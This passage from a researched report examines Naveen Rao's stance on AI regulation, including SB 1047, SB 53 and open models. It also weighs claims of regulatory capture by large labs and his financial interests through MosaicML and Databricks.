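Rao discussed regulation five days after the veto, on This Week in Startups' *Highlighting Data Intelligence with Databricks & Bonbon's Reward Innovation* (2024). The show's page lists a segment of about a minute on regulation and open models. According to Recall's machine-made summary under the same title (2024), Rao called strict rules on open models premature and suggested waiting perhaps five years, until people understood the harms and who should be liable for them. That fits what he said in 2023. It is less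 clear that he criticised SB 1047 itself, since the host may have raised it. A newsletter, One Cerebral's *How this $1.4 Billion Acquisition is Approaching AI*, reports that he did, but it also credits Rao with views on gamification that belong to the programme's next guest. Waiting five years from the episode, until October 2029, is comfortable only if Rao was right that human-level AI is far off.

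Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes. Developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who raise concerns and requires a state department to advise every year on whether the definitions need updating.

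Much of this is what Rao had asked for. Incident reports are a way to get the "better data" he wanted to wait for, and the law leaves companies free to publish their weights. He has no confirmed statement on SB 53 and no confirmed signature on any open letter about the executive order or either bill. Show notes for two other interviews, Foundation Capital's *How to Shape the Future of AI* (2023) and Generative Now's *Naveen Rao*, list regulation and open-model safety as topics but don't record what he said about them.

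### Did Rao accuse the large labs of regulatory capture?

Rao did not, in any words that are certainly his, accuse companies of seeking AI regulation to hurt their competitors. At Cerebral Valley, it was apparently Ghodsi who mocked companies that ask for regulation. When Rao explained the push for regulation to Unusual Ventures, he put some of it down to "different ideological underpinnings", which implies that its supporters meant what they said. His attack on Altman comes closest to such an accusation, but he was doubting that any small group deserved to be trusted with AI, not accusing OpenAI of writing rules to hurt its competitors.

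Investors did make that accusation. In September 2023, according to Mollman, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley got a Los Angeles audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley said the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open models because they knew those models were their biggest threat. Marc Andreessen had warned in June of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman notes that venture capitalists may also profit if the start-ups they back can challenge the leaders.

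SB 1047 was a fair test of the accusation, because large developers should have wanted the bill if strict rules protect them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The accusation fits Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 better. He proposed a government licence for the most powerful models, and a licence keeps newcomers out in a way that liability for disasters does not. A company can sincerely want licensing and still oppose liability. Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

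Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as easily as strict ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that it could hinder goals such as safety. By that standard, the lobbying against SB 1047 is as plausible an example of capture as Altman's licence. In a post on X, Dario Amodei, who has his own interests as head of Anthropic, called the Silicon Valley habit of equating regulation with capture "overly simplified", since many people elsewhere see regulation as a check on corporate power.

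### What Rao stood to gain

Rao had a large financial stake in these questions. He told Orrick that he took "not a single dime" in cash from the sale of MosaicML and converted his whole share into Databricks stock. MosaicML's free models had drawn in customers who paid to train their own, so a ban on open models would have directly hurt the business.

Some regulation would have helped Databricks, which sold software that tracks where data comes from and who may see it. Rao told Unusual Ventures that these tools could show whether a model had been trained on copyrighted or private material and then restrict who could use that model. He thought they would serve the company well in a "world of potential regulation". The speaker on stage, apparently Rao, praised the executive order's focus on transparency and noted "opportunities here in terms of market".

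Rao favoured rules that would help sell his product and opposed those that would threaten it. The compute threshold is an exception, because it was 39 times the compute used to train the largest model his group ever released and would not have affected him for years. He seems to have objected to it because, as an engineer, he was irritated by a bad measure.

None of this makes his arguments wrong. Whether outside researchers find flaws in open models does not depend on who owns Databricks stock, and the Llama 2 experiment is evidence whoever cites it. A financial interest matters more when listeners have to take someone's word, and it can also affect which arguments a person leaves out. Rao talked a lot about the researchers a ban would exclude, but in the Unusual Ventures interview he never mentioned that a released model cannot be recalled.

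In November 2023 Rao complained that many open models came with no account of their training data. He said his company, MosaicML, had listed its sources and would let people look through all of its data, though among trillions of tokens "I guarantee you we've missed something". In March 2024 three authors sued MosaicML and Databricks, alleging that MosaicML had trained its MPT models on pirated books from a collection the company had named as a source. Later that month Databricks released DBRX. It described the model's 12 trillion training tokens as carefully curated text and code but did not list their sources.
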